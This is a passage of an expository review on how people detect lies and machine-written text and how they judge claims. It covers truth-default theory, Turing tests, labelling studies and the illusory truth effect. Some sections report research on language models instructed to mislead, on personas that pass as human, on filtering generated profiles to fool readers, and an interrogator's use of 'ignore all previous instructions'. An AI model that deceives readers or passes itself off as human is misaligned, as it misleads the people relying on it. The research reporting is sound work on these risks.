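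*Eroding the Truth-Default* (2026) suggests that fluent machine text may be weakening people's presumption that what they read is true. If people became 20 percentage points less likely to believe any message, true or false, they would recognise 41% of truths and 67% of lies. Under the formula, their accuracy would still be 54% with an even mix of true and false messages, but it would fall from 59.6% to 43.6% if nine in ten messages were true.

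### How this differs from vigilance

Truth-default theory and epistemic vigilance both predict that people will believe most of what they hear. Both also allow for suspicion, and neither depends on people being good at reading faces. They differ on what happens while a listener trusts someone. In Levine's theory, she usually doesn't consider the possibility of a lie until something prompts her to. Sperber and colleagues think she checks everything she hears to some degree. The difference is hard to test, since a listener who checks and finds nothing wrong behaves just like one who never checked.

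The theories also cover different ground. Levine's concerns honesty, while vigilance also covers honest mistakes.

Levine and Sperber also explain honesty differently. Levine holds that people tell the truth unless they have a reason to lie, whereas Sperber argues, for example in his reply to Michaelian, that people are honest largely because listeners are vigilant. Poor performance in lie-detection experiments does not show which explanation is right, because the judges could not check anything or find out what the speaker stood to gain.

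### How people discover lies in daily life

Outside the laboratory, people seldom catch a lie by watching the liar. Park, Levine and colleagues (2002), cited by Bond and DePaulo, asked people how they had discovered a lie. Respondents rarely mentioned the liar's behaviour at the time. Most discoveries took days, weeks or months, and involved physical evidence or information from other people.

These accounts are limited to lies that people discovered, and people may forget a slight unease that first made them look for evidence. Still, the findings fit the experiments well. If behaviour reveals little, people will have to discover lies by other means.

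Discovering a lie late protects people less than detecting it immediately would, because the listener may already have acted on it, for example by buying shares. But the prospect of later discovery still deters some liars. Later discovery also doesn't depend on the source having a body, since a bank statement can contradict a program's claim as well as a person's.

### What a voice gives away

The voice seems to carry more information than the face. In Bond and DePaulo's review, judges who could only see the speaker were right about 50.5% of the time, compared with 53% for those who could only hear the speaker and 54% for those who could do both.

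Goupil, Ponsot and colleagues (2021), in *Listeners' perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker*, studied what makes speech sound unreliable. They created pairs of made-up words, randomly changing their pitch, loudness and speed, and played 880 pairs to each of 20 French speakers. The listeners chose the word in each pair that sounded more dishonest in one session, and the one that sounded more certain in another session a week before or after.

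The same vocal pattern influenced how listeners judged both certainty and honesty. A falling pitch, for example, made a speaker sound more certain and more honest. The researchers suggest that listeners are responding to signs of mental effort, which could come from doubt as well as from lying. An honest person who is unsure of her answer may therefore sound much like a liar. When listeners learned that the speakers might want to deceive them, they judged certainty as before but began to differ widely from one another in how they judged honesty.

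In later experiments, the researchers gave new recordings the same vocal pattern. Listeners recognised it in other languages, and it automatically affected their memory for spoken words. This somewhat supports Sperber's idea that people monitor speech all the time, though Levine could reply that noticing an odd tone is the kind of event that prompts suspicion. The experiments tested listeners' perceptions and do not show that real liars sound this way. Hartwig and Bond found that sounding uncertain correlated at 0.43 with being judged deceptive but only 0.14 with lying.

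Text removes the cues of voice and face, yet readers seem to lose little ability to spot lies. In Bond and DePaulo's review, people who read transcripts told lies from truths about as well as people who heard the speakers, with or without seeing them, and better than people who watched without sound. Readers believed fewer messages than people who watched with sound. The greater loss may be that readers cannot hear when a speaker is honestly unsure. Someone who reads "the last train leaves at 11.40" cannot tell whether the writer would have hesitated over the time when speaking, unless the writer adds "I think".

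### What a model has to hide

A model needs no more effort to write a false sentence than a true one, so its text contains no hesitation or strain that could reveal a falsehood. Such cues therefore fail the first condition for transfer, which is availability.

A model can nevertheless do something that resembles lying. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) distinguishes it from hallucination, the usual term for a model's unintended false statements, by comparing a model's answers with and without a reason to deceive:

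$$P(\text{hallucination})=1-P(\text{truth})$$

$$P(\text{lying})=1-P(\text{truth}\mid\text{lying intent})$$

Here "lying intent" means that the model's instructions are to mislead, or to pursue a goal that misleading would help it reach, such as selling a product by any means. The definition of lying applies to questions the model can answer correctly. If a model answers 95% of such questions correctly under ordinary instructions and 10% when told to mislead, its hallucination rate is 5% and its lying rate is 90%. A researcher can measure both rates by changing the instructions and asking again, but a reader usually has a single answer and cannot see the instructions behind it.

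Readers may also treat the two kinds of falsehood differently. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" for talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true, which arguably describes a model's mistakes better than "lying" does. PsyPost's *New psychology research reveals the insidious nature of bullshit* reports experiments in which participants learned that a person praising a pizza was either a liar or a bullshitter. Two weeks later, those who had heard about the bullshitter liked the pizza more than those who had heard about the liar. The researchers also found that people were more willing to dismiss a known lie entirely. The speakers were human, so it is unclear whether people also discount a model's careless errors too little.

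### Experiments with machine-written falsehoods

Kleinberg and colleagues tested whether a model could make human lies more convincing. In their first study, 981 participants each judged ten stories. Some saw the false stories as people had written them, and others saw versions that OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo had rewritten to appear truthful. The true stories were not rewritten.

Participants who judged truthfulness directly did no better than chance on the original stories. When the model had rewritten the false stories without detailed guidance, participants rated them as more truthful than the true ones, by 6.3 to 5.9 on a scale from 0 to 10. The study's design may partly explain this small difference, because the model had rewritten only the false stories.

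Other participants rated only how detailed each story was, because earlier research had found detail to be a useful sign of truth. Their ratings separated true from invented stories modestly well when the stories were in their original form, with an effect size of 0.30. In a second study, with 302 participants, the researchers used the newer GPT-4o to rewrite the stories and told it that readers would be looking for detail. The effect size fell to −0.04, so the cue no longer worked. Machine editing did not always make the cue useless, however. When the model rewrote stories to fool a computer program instead, people's ratings of detail still separated true stories from invented ones, with an effect size of 0.36.

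In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), 123 students answered difficult questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions by text with GPT-4.5, which had instructions to argue for a particular answer, whether right or wrong. After each conversation, the students learned the correct answer.

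In the last conversation, the model always argued against the student's original choice. Students adopted its answer 82% of the time when it was false and 76% of the time when it was true. This difference could easily be due to chance, but there was no sign that students could tell when the model's argument was false. In the first conversation, before students knew anything about the model's record, they adopted true answers more often than false ones (81% versus 61%), though this difference was not statistically significant either. Across all four experiments, arguing for the truth made the model more persuasive only with participants who were already very confident of their answers.

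The students had little relevant knowledge, since they had answered only 49% of the original questions correctly and the last conversation was about a question they were particularly unsure of. They might have resisted more in subjects they knew well. The experiment also measured whether they accepted an answer, not whether they could pick out lies.

Afterwards, the students could say how often the model had been wrong, but not why. When it had been wrong in all of the first four conversations, they gave an average rating of 5.7 out of 7 to the idea that it had made mistakes and 5.9 to the correct explanation, that someone had instructed it to mislead them. In another experiment, without feedback, a model that was always wrong persuaded people 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that was always right.

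Jones and colleagues also compared the model with human advisers, and participants followed the model's advice more often (83% against 65%). This measures how much people relied on each adviser, so it does not show that human lies are easier to detect. Neither research team ran a direct counterpart of the older experiments, in which people would judge true and false statements written by a model alongside similar ones written by people.

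Readers who have evidence to consult don't have to judge from the wording. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) asked people to judge whether an AI tool had extracted information correctly from documents. Some had the full source text, others had passages the tool had retrieved from it, and others had an explanation written by a language model. People with the retrieved passages judged about as accurately as those with the full text, and the researchers recommend passages as a reasonable compromise between accuracy and speed.

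## Recognising that a text was written by a machine

Much of what people read comes without any evidence to check it against. For example, a host on a rental site writes that she has lived in the old town for twenty years and that her daughters like to show guests the bakery downstairs. If a person wrote this, a reader can infer that the writer put some effort into it, has probably been inside the bakery, and wants to attract paying guests without angering them. If a language model wrote it, the text took almost no effort and the model has never been to the bakery. The reader then has to consider the motives of whoever ran the program, who may have posted a hundred similar profiles.

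Recognition matters for reviews, profiles, news items and messages whose authorship is unclear, whereas someone who opens ChatGPT already knows that a machine is answering. *Human Heuristics for AI-Generated Language Are Flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022) cites earlier findings that people are more likely to share private information with a program, and to follow its recommendations, if they think it is human.

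### Profiles written by early models

Jakesch and his co-authors ran six experiments with 4,600 participants. They collected real profiles from Airbnb hosts, users of the dating site OkCupid and freelancers looking for work. They trained two early OpenAI models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, on these profiles and had them write new ones. In the main experiments, each participant read 12 or 16 profiles, knowing that an AI system had written some of them, and guessed which ones.

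Participants correctly judged whether a text was written by a machine 50–52% of the time. Neither a bonus for accuracy nor being told after each guess whether it was correct made a difference. But participants agreed with one another more often than they would have by guessing at random. If valid cues had caused that much agreement, accuracy would have been 62–66%, so participants must have shared some mistaken ideas about how machines write.

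The researchers compared the features that made readers suspect a machine with the features that machine-written profiles actually had:

| Feature of the profile | Change in the odds that readers thought a machine wrote it | Change in the odds that a machine did write it |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | +8% | +47% |
| Nonsense | +11% | +23% |
| Grammatical problems | +5% | −15% |
| Long words | +3% | −22% |
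| Rare pairs of words | +4% | −33% |
| Contractions | −5% | +13% |
| Words about family | −9% | no clear difference |
| First-person pronouns | −8% | no clear difference |

Of these features, only repetition and nonsense helped readers judge correctly. Readers took long words and unusual phrases as signs of a machine, but these were more common in human profiles, probably because a program that picks likely next words produces fewer odd combinations. Readers also thought that anyone who wrote about "my daughters" must be a person, but a model trained on thousands of real profiles will mention daughters about as often as real hosts do.

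Hartwig and Bond found that people trying to catch liars mostly use the right cues, but that these cues are weak. Readers of the profiles also had weak cues. They would have been 59% accurate if they had used only the valid ones, but they lost this small advantage over guessing because they relied on invalid ones as well.

Readers' mistakes are easy to exploit because they are predictable. The researchers built programs that predicted whether readers would think a profile was human. The programs were right only about 58% of the time, but that was enough. Without improving the language models, the researchers could generate many profiles and keep those the programs rated most likely to pass as human. New participants judged 65.7% of the selected profiles to be human, compared with 51.7% of those written by people.

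### What newer studies have found

*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies published in 2025 and 2026. Only two of its 24 estimates of accuracy for text were clearly above chance. In one, 576 Hungarian readers correctly identified whether a person or a machine had written a story 66% of the time. The other came from a study of only 21 people in online conversations, who were 85% accurate when they knew in advance that their partner might be a chatbot and 52% accurate when they did not.

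This count slightly understates readers' ability. Ramos calculated the uncertainty of each estimate from the number of judges, regardless of how many texts each one read. By that method, even two judges who were right every time would have a margin of error extending down to 34% accuracy. In one study, two people who assessed applications to a physical therapy course identified machine-written statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, but because there were only two of them, the review does not count the result as clearly above chance. Still, most of the larger studies found accuracy close to chance.

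In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) used a website called JudgeGPT, where visitors rated short news items on separate scales for human or machine authorship and for whether they were real or fake. The paper reports that 1,054 people made 2,318 judgments of items from six models, including GPT-4o and some small models that anyone can download. Ratings of authorship did not differ significantly between human and machine text, or between models.

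The study is weaker evidence than its size suggests. About 98% of its items were machine-written, so there was little human text for comparison. The paper also says that all 1,054 participants judged at least five items, which would make at least 5,270 judgments, but it reports fewer.

*Eroding the Truth-Default* is by the same three researchers and analyses 918 judgments by 154 people on the same website, so it is not independent confirmation. It concerns source monitoring, which is how people work out where information came from. Both papers report a correlation of 0.35 between people's familiarity with fake news and their accuracy about authorship, 0.29 between familiarity and accuracy about whether the news was real, and −0.10 between political extremity and accuracy about authorship. Three identical results would be very unlikely in separate samples, so the papers probably share data,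 although neither reports this. The smaller paper also reports that GPT-4's text seemed far more human than any other model's. The larger paper does not report this difference, so it may have been a fluke.

Readers did better in *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026). People and models responded to 60 scenarios, many of them moral dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a bridge to stop a trolley from killing five people. Other participants read the answers and justifications and guessed whether a person or a model had written each, earning a small bonus for every correct guess. They were 64% accurate with one model and 71% with a slightly newer one.

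The study appeared in August 2026 but used models from the GPT-3.5 family, which were several years old. Their answers were often recognisable because they repeated the wording of the question, as in "it is not appropriate to...". They were also longer than people's answers and had fewer typing errors. When the researchers had a model shorten the older model's answers and add typing errors, participants' accuracy fell but stayed above chance. Participants still treated typing errors as a sign of a human author, even though the machine's answers now contained as many as people's did.

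### Turing tests

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to decide which is the person. Interrogators can ask whatever they like, so they might recognise a machine more reliably than people who read a finished text.

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, recruited 126 students and 158 online participants and analysed 1,023 five-minute games. The models' instructions greatly affected how often they passed as human. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 only to convince the interrogator that it was human, interrogators chose it over the real person 36% of the time. When they also told it to behave like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang, interrogators chose it 73% of the time. Interrogators chose Meta's LLaMa-3.1 38% of the time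 without this persona and 56% of the time with it.

If interrogators could not tell the machine from a person, it would have fooled them about 50% of the time. It fooled them 73% of the time, so they were relying on cues that favoured the machine, much as readers of the selected profiles had done. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, fooled them only 23% of the time, which shows that they were paying attention.

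In 61% of games interrogators made small talk, for example by asking about the other party's day or job, which was a poor choice because a model can easily invent the answers. The most accurate interrogators said something bizarre to see how the other party reacted, or tried commands such as "ignore all previous instructions". Interrogators were also right more often when they decided that the party who did not know something was the human, since a machine trained on so much text has to feign ignorance. Few people would test a stranger in these ways after receiving a friendly message.

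*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a model also passed a Turing test in Finnish. Of the 66 people who registered for the experiment in May 2026, 55 used language models at least once a month, so regular contact with chatbots evidently does not guarantee that someone will recognise one.

### Readers who can tell

Some people are very good at recognising machine-written articles. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid freelancers to read articles of up to 1,000 words. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and a language model wrote the other half from the same headlines. Of the first five readers, four rarely used language models, or never used them for writing, and did little better than chance. The fifth edited machine-written text every day and was almost always right. The researchers then found four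 more people with similar experience, who also did well.

On the first 60 articles, these five experts identified 92.7% of the machine-written ones and wrongly suspected about 4% of the human ones. The other four readers felt nearly as confident, but they identified only 56.7% of the machine-written articles and wrongly suspected about 52% of the human ones. The experts then read 240 more articles, including some by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and some by o1-pro, which was a new OpenAI model at the time. Their majority vote was wrong on one of the 300 articles.

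An expert's suspicion is strong evidence, but its value also depends on how common machine text is. Suppose that a machine wrote one in ten of the articles on a website. If an expert with the average record suspects one of them, the odds that a machine wrote it are

$$\frac{0.10}{0.90}\times\frac{0.927}{0.040}\approx 2.6$$

which is a probability of about 72%. More than a quarter of the articles she suspects would still be the work of people. Suspicion from one of the inexperienced readers would raise the probability only from 10% to 11%.

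The experts' most common clue was vocabulary, such as "testament" and "crucial". They also noticed sentences built on "not only... but also", lists of exactly three items, and quotations in which every speaker sounded like the author. One expert noticed the names Emily and Sarah, at least one of which appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles. The inexperienced readers suspected any fancy word or neutral tone. They also thought good grammar was a sign of a human author, whereas the experts knew that people make more mistakes than machines do.

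In the hardest test, the researchers compiled the experts' clues into a guidebook and told o1-pro to avoid them. The experts' majority vote was still right about all 60 articles. But one expert, who had done well with the earlier models, identified only 17% of o1-pro's ordinary articles and none of those written with the guidebook. This expert had taken contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and o1-pro used both.

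Five people cannot show how common this skill is. They also had to write a paragraph explaining each verdict, so they read far more carefully than someone scrolling through the news. Most people have only their own judgement, which is less reliable than a majority vote of five.

### Why the results differ

*Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* warns that studies of this kind differ in almost every respect, including genre, language, participants and model, so any explanation of their conflicting results is partly guesswork. Comparisons within each study are more useful.

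A lack of cues cannot fully explain why people struggle to recognise machine-written text. Most readers also don't know where to look for the cues that exist. According to *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), the most advanced language models can identify machine-written text from a single document, and they seldom mistake human writing for machine writing. *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle* reports that statistical analysis of style revealed which Japanese texts were machine-written, but members of the public had difficulty telling.

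Longer texts contain more clues, but the extra length doesn't help readers who look for the wrong ones. Russell and colleagues' inexperienced readers saw the same full-length articles as the experts and still did little better than chance. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), which asked people to tell real group discussions from machine-made ones, also found no significant effect of length. Money seems to matter even less, because the bonus Jakesch and colleagues offered had no effect.

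Experience matters more, but only some kinds help. Jones and Bergen found no consistent relationship between how often people used chatbots and how well they identified them. Russell and colleagues' experts often used language models for writing and editing, and so had seen the same phrases many times. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes has little reason to notice its style. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) suggests that seeing more machine text mixed in with human text online does not help, and may make machine text seem more human.

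Genre probably also affects how well readers recognise machine-written text. A model can include stock conclusions and invented quotations in a news article, but these would not fit in a ten-word chat message. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites an experiment on poetry in which readers were only 46.6% accurate and rated the machine's poems higher for rhythm and beauty.

Instructions to a model can remove many of the remaining clues. The slang that misled one of Russell and colleagues' experts was also part of the persona that made GPT-4.5 so convincing. Human writers can adapt too. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), 251 judges compared essays by writers who had been warned about AI detection with essays by writers who had not, and chose the warned writers as human 54% of the time.

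Nobody seems to have tested Russell and colleagues' experts in a Turing test against a model with a persona. Doing so would help to distinguish these explanations. The experts' skill may also become outdated quickly, because developers can change which words a model overuses in its next version.

### What readers gain from knowing

A reader who recognises machine text can stop treating its fluency as a sign of expertise and its anecdotes as evidence of experience, but still has to work out which of its claims are true. *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* suggests that people can sometimes do this without recognising that a machine wrote the text. In the study, 99 Polish students each read one machine-written conversation about exercise and mental health. Those who were more aware of the limits of their own knowledge found the pseudoscientific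 versions less credible, but were no better at recognising that a machine was involved. Only 33 students read each version, so the result needs repeating.

Labels would spare readers from having to guess whether a machine wrote a text. Jakesch and colleagues suggest giving models a recognisable "accent", while Loth and colleagues favour attaching a verifiable record of a text's origin at creation. Both proposals depend on readers using the information.

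*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which about 1,600 Americans each read a machine-written message about a public policy. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved opinions by nearly ten percentage points on average. Most participants believed the labels, but the labels had no significant effect on how far their opinions moved or on how accurate they thought the message was. The word "expert" may have reassured some of them, so a plainer label might work differently.

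Knowing or suspecting that a machine is involved can still reduce trust. Jakesch and colleagues cite research in which people trusted others less when they suspected them of using AI to write their profiles. The study of intellectual humility cites another experiment, in which warning readers about possible AI authorship lowered their trust in the text without making them better at recognising AI-written text. Such a warning also reduces trust in honest human authors.

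Readers can distrust an author and still be persuaded by the message, because trust and persuasion depend on different things. A reader uses a rental host's profile to judge the host, so it is of little use if she did not write it, but a reader can assess the reasons in a policy argument regardless of who wrote them. However, as in Akbulut and colleagues' experiments, we cannot tell from the change in opinion alone whether good reasons or false claims persuaded people, so it is unclear whether the label failed to protect them.

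Garcia and colleagues' participants, by contrast, agreed less with moral judgments that they believed came from a machine. But they formed those beliefs themselves, so they may have disliked a judgment first and then decided that a machine had made it. In the most emotionally difficult dilemmas, they agreed more with the machine's answers than with people's, but tended to attribute the answers they liked to people. Gallegos and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning the labels at random.

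Disclosure may also change how readers see human work. Garcia and colleagues describe earlier research on persuasive writing, such as advertisements, in which readers often rated the machine's work higher than people's. Telling readers who had written each piece narrowed the gap without lowering their opinion of the machine's work. They seem to have rated the human work higher because they knew a person had written it.

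Even an accurate label identifies only the kind of author, so a reader would still not know what instructions the model had.

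## Checking claims against prior knowledge, and the pull of fluent prose

Plausibility checking means comparing a claim with what one already believes. A reader who knows something about the subject can often judge a claim this way without knowing who or what wrote it. If a chatbot's answer mentions a railway station on her street and there isn't one, she will know that the answer is wrong, whatever instructions the model had.

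### How plausibility checking works

Sperber and colleagues argue that plausibility checking takes little extra effort, because it uses work that people already do to understand a statement. To see the point of what someone says, a listener recalls a few related beliefs and combines them with the new information. Suppose she thinks Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells her that he is 22. To work out what this means, she recalls that doctors study for many years, so she can notice that the three ideas conflict without searching everything she knows.

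Her response depends on how sure she is of her own belief and how much she trusts the speaker. If a drunk in the street says there is a white elephant round the corner, she can dismiss it. If she had guessed from Gil's face that he was in his early twenties and he says he is 29, she corrects her guess. It is harder when she is confident of both her belief and the speaker, because she then has to give up some of her confidence in one or the other. Sperber and colleagues expect people to make the smallest change that removes the conflict. She might doubt Lucy, or doubt that Gil is a doctor, but she is unlikely to revise her view of how long medical training takes.

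The odds calculation used earlier for fluent prose also shows how far a statement should change someone's mind. Suppose a speaker is nine times as likely to make a claim if it is true as if it is false. A listener who thought the claim had a 50% chance of being true should now be 90% sure of it. If she started at 10%, she should now be at 50%, and if she started at 1%, at only about 8%. A listener can therefore reasonably disbelieve a very surprising claim even from a fairly reliable speaker. But the result depends on the accuracy of her first estimate, so someone with a firm misconception will reject a correction by the same reasoning.

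People also tend to give advice too little weight compared with their own opinion. In a typical experiment on this, participants make an estimate, see someone else's and then make a final one. Researchers calculate the weight they gave the advice as

$$w=\frac{\text{final estimate}-\text{first estimate}}{\text{advice}-\text{first estimate}}$$

Someone who guesses that a bridge is 200 metres long, sees someone else's estimate of 300 metres and settles on 230 has given the advice a weight of 0.3. If the other person knows about as much as she does, a weight of 0.5 would usually serve her better, but people commonly give less. This bias towards one's own view limits the harm bad advice can do, but it also reduces the benefit of good advice, because it does not help anyone tell the two apart.

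It is unclear whether people are equally stubborn with machines. *Beyond checking* (Wei and Shang, 2026), a review of research on university students' use of AI, describes a classroom experiment in which students received advice that was right half the time. The advice was labelled as coming from either AI or other students, but was otherwise the same. How much the students relied on the AI advice depended partly on what they already knew. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people followed a model's advice more often than a human adviser's, but they knew little about the questions and so had no strong opinions to defend.

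### Do people believe first and check afterwards?

Plausibility checking would be a weaker defence if people had to believe a statement in order to understand it. In *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990) argue that they do, and compare the mind to a library that labels only its fiction. A new novel arrives without a label, so it looks like non-fiction until a librarian reads it. They suggest that people who understand a statement store it as true, and need further effort to mark it as false. If the library labelled both kinds of book, a missing label would mean only that no one had read the book yet.

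They tested this with the supposed Hopi words mentioned earlier. Thirty-five students saw statements such as "A twyrin is a doctor" for eight seconds each, most of them followed by the word "true" or "false". On some trials, a tone sounded just after this word, and the students had to press a button as quickly as possible. Later, they had to classify each statement as true, false, shown without a verdict, or never seen.

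The interruption made almost no difference to true statements, which students identified correctly 55% of the time without it and 58% with it. But the share of false statements they identified correctly fell from 55% to 35%. Students called false statements true 21% of the time without the interruption and 33% with it, which accounts for 12 of the 20 percentage points. That 12-point rise narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The rest of the fall came from students who thought they had seen the statement without a verdict, or thought they had never seen it.

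When the students wrongly thought they recognised a new statement, they called it false more often than true (8% against 3%), so they were not just guessing "true" whenever they were unsure.

*You can't not believe everything you read* (1993), by Gilbert and two co-authors, reports similar results with more realistic material. Participants read false information about a criminal defendant, and those who were doing another task at the same time believed it and let it influence the sentence they recommended. This research has been widely influential, and Mercier (2017) lists the 1990 paper among academic sources for the claim that people are gullible.

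Participants in the Hopi-word experiment could not check the claims for plausibility, because nobody has prior beliefs about twyrins. Gilbert and his co-authors chose nonsense words so that participants would have to rely on the word "true" or "false". Richter, Schroeder and Woehrmann note that most of the evidence for the theory comes from experiments with made-up facts.

In *Believe It or Not*, Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) kept the interruptions but changed the statements. Twenty students saw photographs of people, each with a statement and a note of whether it was true of that person. Some statements, such as "this person owns a television", are informative if false, because someone without a television is unusual. Others, such as "this person drinks tea for breakfast", reveal almost nothing if false. Interrupted students were more likely to remember false statements of the uninformative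 kind as true, as Gilbert had found, but the interruption had no effect with the informative kind.

In a second experiment, 16 students read similar statements and then decided as quickly as possible whether a string of letters was an English word. People do this faster when they have a related idea in mind. For example, the word "optimist" might follow "this person thinks that things turn out for the best". On average, students recognised such words in 626 milliseconds if they knew the statement was true, 698 if they did not yet know whether it was true, and 721 if they knew it was false. If people automatically believed whatever they understood, the undecided statements should have had the same effect as the true ones.

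Both samples were small. The second experiment also had no comparison with unrelated words, so an undecided statement might still have produced a weak inclination to believe it. But the results are hard to reconcile with the view that understanding a statement always means believing it.

Hasson and his co-authors attribute the difference to how people remember falsehoods. Someone who learns that George has no television can remember him as an unusual, bookish person. Someone who learns that a twyrin is not a doctor can only remember the original statement and that it was false, and an interruption can keep her from storing the second part. Their second experiment did not fully support this explanation, because false statements did not make students faster at recognising words for the opposite, such as "pessimist".

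Sperber and colleagues attribute Gilbert's result to the irrelevance of the Hopi statements. They add that "true" is a sensible guess about a statement nobody cares about, because the speaker asserted it. Gilbert's check for guessing does not rule this out, because it used statements that nobody had asserted.

The experiments on criminal defendants are harder for Sperber and colleagues to explain, because the information clearly mattered to the defendant's sentence. Hasson and his co-authors reply that the statements about defendants, too, were uninformative when false. Gilbert's team had deliberately chosen statements that participants could not reverse to get a true one.

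Together, the experiments suggest that people can suspend belief, but that a distracted reader may retain a false claim if she learns little else from knowing it is false. Many errors in reference material are like this. If a chatbot gives the wrong year for a treaty, a reader who learns that the year is wrong still can't infer when the countries signed it.

### Why easy statements seem true

Processing fluency is the ease with which someone reads or understands a message, and people tend to take it as a sign of truth. This is usually reasonable when the source is a person. Explaining a complicated subject smoothly takes some knowledge of it, as Maynard points out, so a clear explanation is evidence that the speaker understands it. Familiar statements are also easy to process. If people hear true statements more often than false ones, a familiar statement is more likely to be true than an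 unfamiliar one.

But people also find a false statement easier to process when they have met it before, which makes them more inclined to believe it. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015), Fazio and colleagues found that repetition made false statements seem truer even to people who knew better, whom psychologists had generally assumed would be unaffected. For example, someone who knows that the Pacific is the largest ocean may still find the claim that it is the Atlantic more believable after reading it several times. Fazio and colleagues call this "knowledge neglect", because people have the relevant knowledge but don't use it.

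These findings are compatible with a fairly good defence. Someone who moves from "certainly false" to "probably false" after a claim is repeated has been influenced but still disbelieves it. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) re-examines Fazio and colleagues' model, in which fluency tends to outweigh knowledge, so their explanation is still under discussion.

Whether people use their knowledge also seems to depend on what they are trying to do. Maynard cites an experiment in which the illusory truth effect persisted despite explicit warnings. But Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh (2020), in *An initial accuracy focus prevents illusory truth*, report that people can avoid it by concentrating on accuracy from the start. One possible reason is that people can learn about a bias from a warning and still not compare each statement with what they know.

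A tax lawyer can write fluently about a tax treaty and still be very hard to follow, so fluent writing is not always easy to read. The experiments on repetition concern how easily people process a statement, whereas much of Maynard's argument concerns how smoothly a machine produces one. The experiments support his argument to the extent that polished prose is easier to read, but they do not show how much more people believe a claim because a model has written it well.

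### Knowledge and fluency when a machine is writing

Plausibility checking carries over to machine text better than most defences because it relies on the reader's own knowledge. Someone who knows Lisbon well should notice a wrong street in a chatbot's itinerary as easily as in a friend's, but a reader who has never been there has almost nothing to check either itinerary against.

A general sense of what sounds right is less useful, because a model produces likely sequences of words and its mistakes often resemble the truth. For example, it may invent a book with a believable title and attribute it to someone who really works in the field. A reader will probably need to know which books that person has written to spot the error.

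Fluency and length are no longer valid cues to knowledge. A person who can explain an answer at length usually knows something about the subject, but a model can extend any answer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the extra length did not improve their accuracy.

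Repetition is another cue that a machine can produce without adding evidence. If the illusory truth effect applies within a single answer, a chatbot may make its conclusion more believable just by stating it in both the first line and the last.

*Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* provides more encouraging evidence. In the study, 99 Polish students each read one of three conversations that GPT-4 had written in the same format and at similar length. One gave accurate information on topics such as stress hormones. A moderately pseudoscientific version claimed that exercise "detoxifies the brain" and could completely replace psychotherapy for depression. The most extreme version claimed that electromagnetic fields from contracting muscles realign pathways in the brain.

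On a scale from 1 to 7, students rated the credibility of the accurate conversation at 5.3 on average, compared with 3.7 for the moderate pseudoscience and 3.4 for the extreme version. The researchers had kept the style similar, so the students must have been responding largely to the content, and fluent prose did not prevent them from noticing that something was wrong. But they did not clearly distinguish moderate from extreme pseudoscience, and at least half of those who read the moderate version rated it 4 or higher. The three groups also did not differ significantly in how willing they were to share what they had read.

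The researchers measured intellectual humility by asking students how far they agreed with nine statements, such as "I don't know everything about health". The correlation between humility and perceived credibility was −0.39 for the moderately pseudoscientific text and −0.46 for the extreme one, but almost zero (−0.04) for the accurate one. They interpret humility as a filter that makes people doubt bad information without making them doubt everything. They conclude that vigilance towards content still works on machine text, and that teaching people to assess content may protect them better than teaching them to recognise AI.

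The evidence for this filter is weaker than it looks from the separate correlations. With such small groups, the difference between the correlations for the accurate and the extreme versions was not statistically significant. When the researchers combined the two pseudoscientific groups, they did find a significant difference, but they call the result "suggestive rather than conclusive".

The study also did not measure how much the students knew about health, so the humbler students may have been better informed. Over 70% of students gave themselves the highest score on some of the humility questions, so those questions did little to distinguish between them. Because there was only one conversation of each kind, the results may depend on its particular claims. The study shows that students could resist some machine-written pseudoscience, but without human-written conversations for comparison,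 it cannot show whether they would have resisted a person's more easily.

Maynard speculates that knowledgeable people may use AI more often, and may check its answers less carefully because they trust themselves to notice mistakes. An expert programmer, for example, may spot an error in a model's code but not notice that the model has influenced how she thinks about the problem. Nobody had tested this directly when he wrote. The finding on humility fits the idea that overconfidence makes people less careful, but it concerns beliefs about health in general, not confidence in spotting a machine's errors.

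### Asking the model whether it is right

A reader who doesn't know enough to judge an answer can ask the model to judge it for her. Maynard distinguishes this from other ways of saving mental effort. Someone who asks a chatbot for the capital of a country still has to decide whether to believe the answer. If she asks whether an argument is good or whether she should trust a source, she has delegated the evaluation too.

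Maynard worries that people who often do this may gradually stop evaluating information for themselves. He cites a survey of 666 people in which those who used AI more tended to score lower on critical thinking. As he acknowledges, people less inclined to think critically may use AI more, so the survey does not show that AI caused the difference.

Asking the same model to check its answer can still be useful, because it may give a different answer the second time and so reveal that something is wrong. But Wei and Shang point out that this is not an independent check, since the model may repeat the same unsupported claim. Suppose that a model is right 90% of the time. When asked "Are you sure?", it confirms 95% of its correct answers, but also 60% of its wrong ones. (These numbers are inventions.) After it confirms an answer, the odds that the answer is correct are

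$$\frac{0.90}{0.10}\times\frac{0.95}{0.60}\approx 14$$

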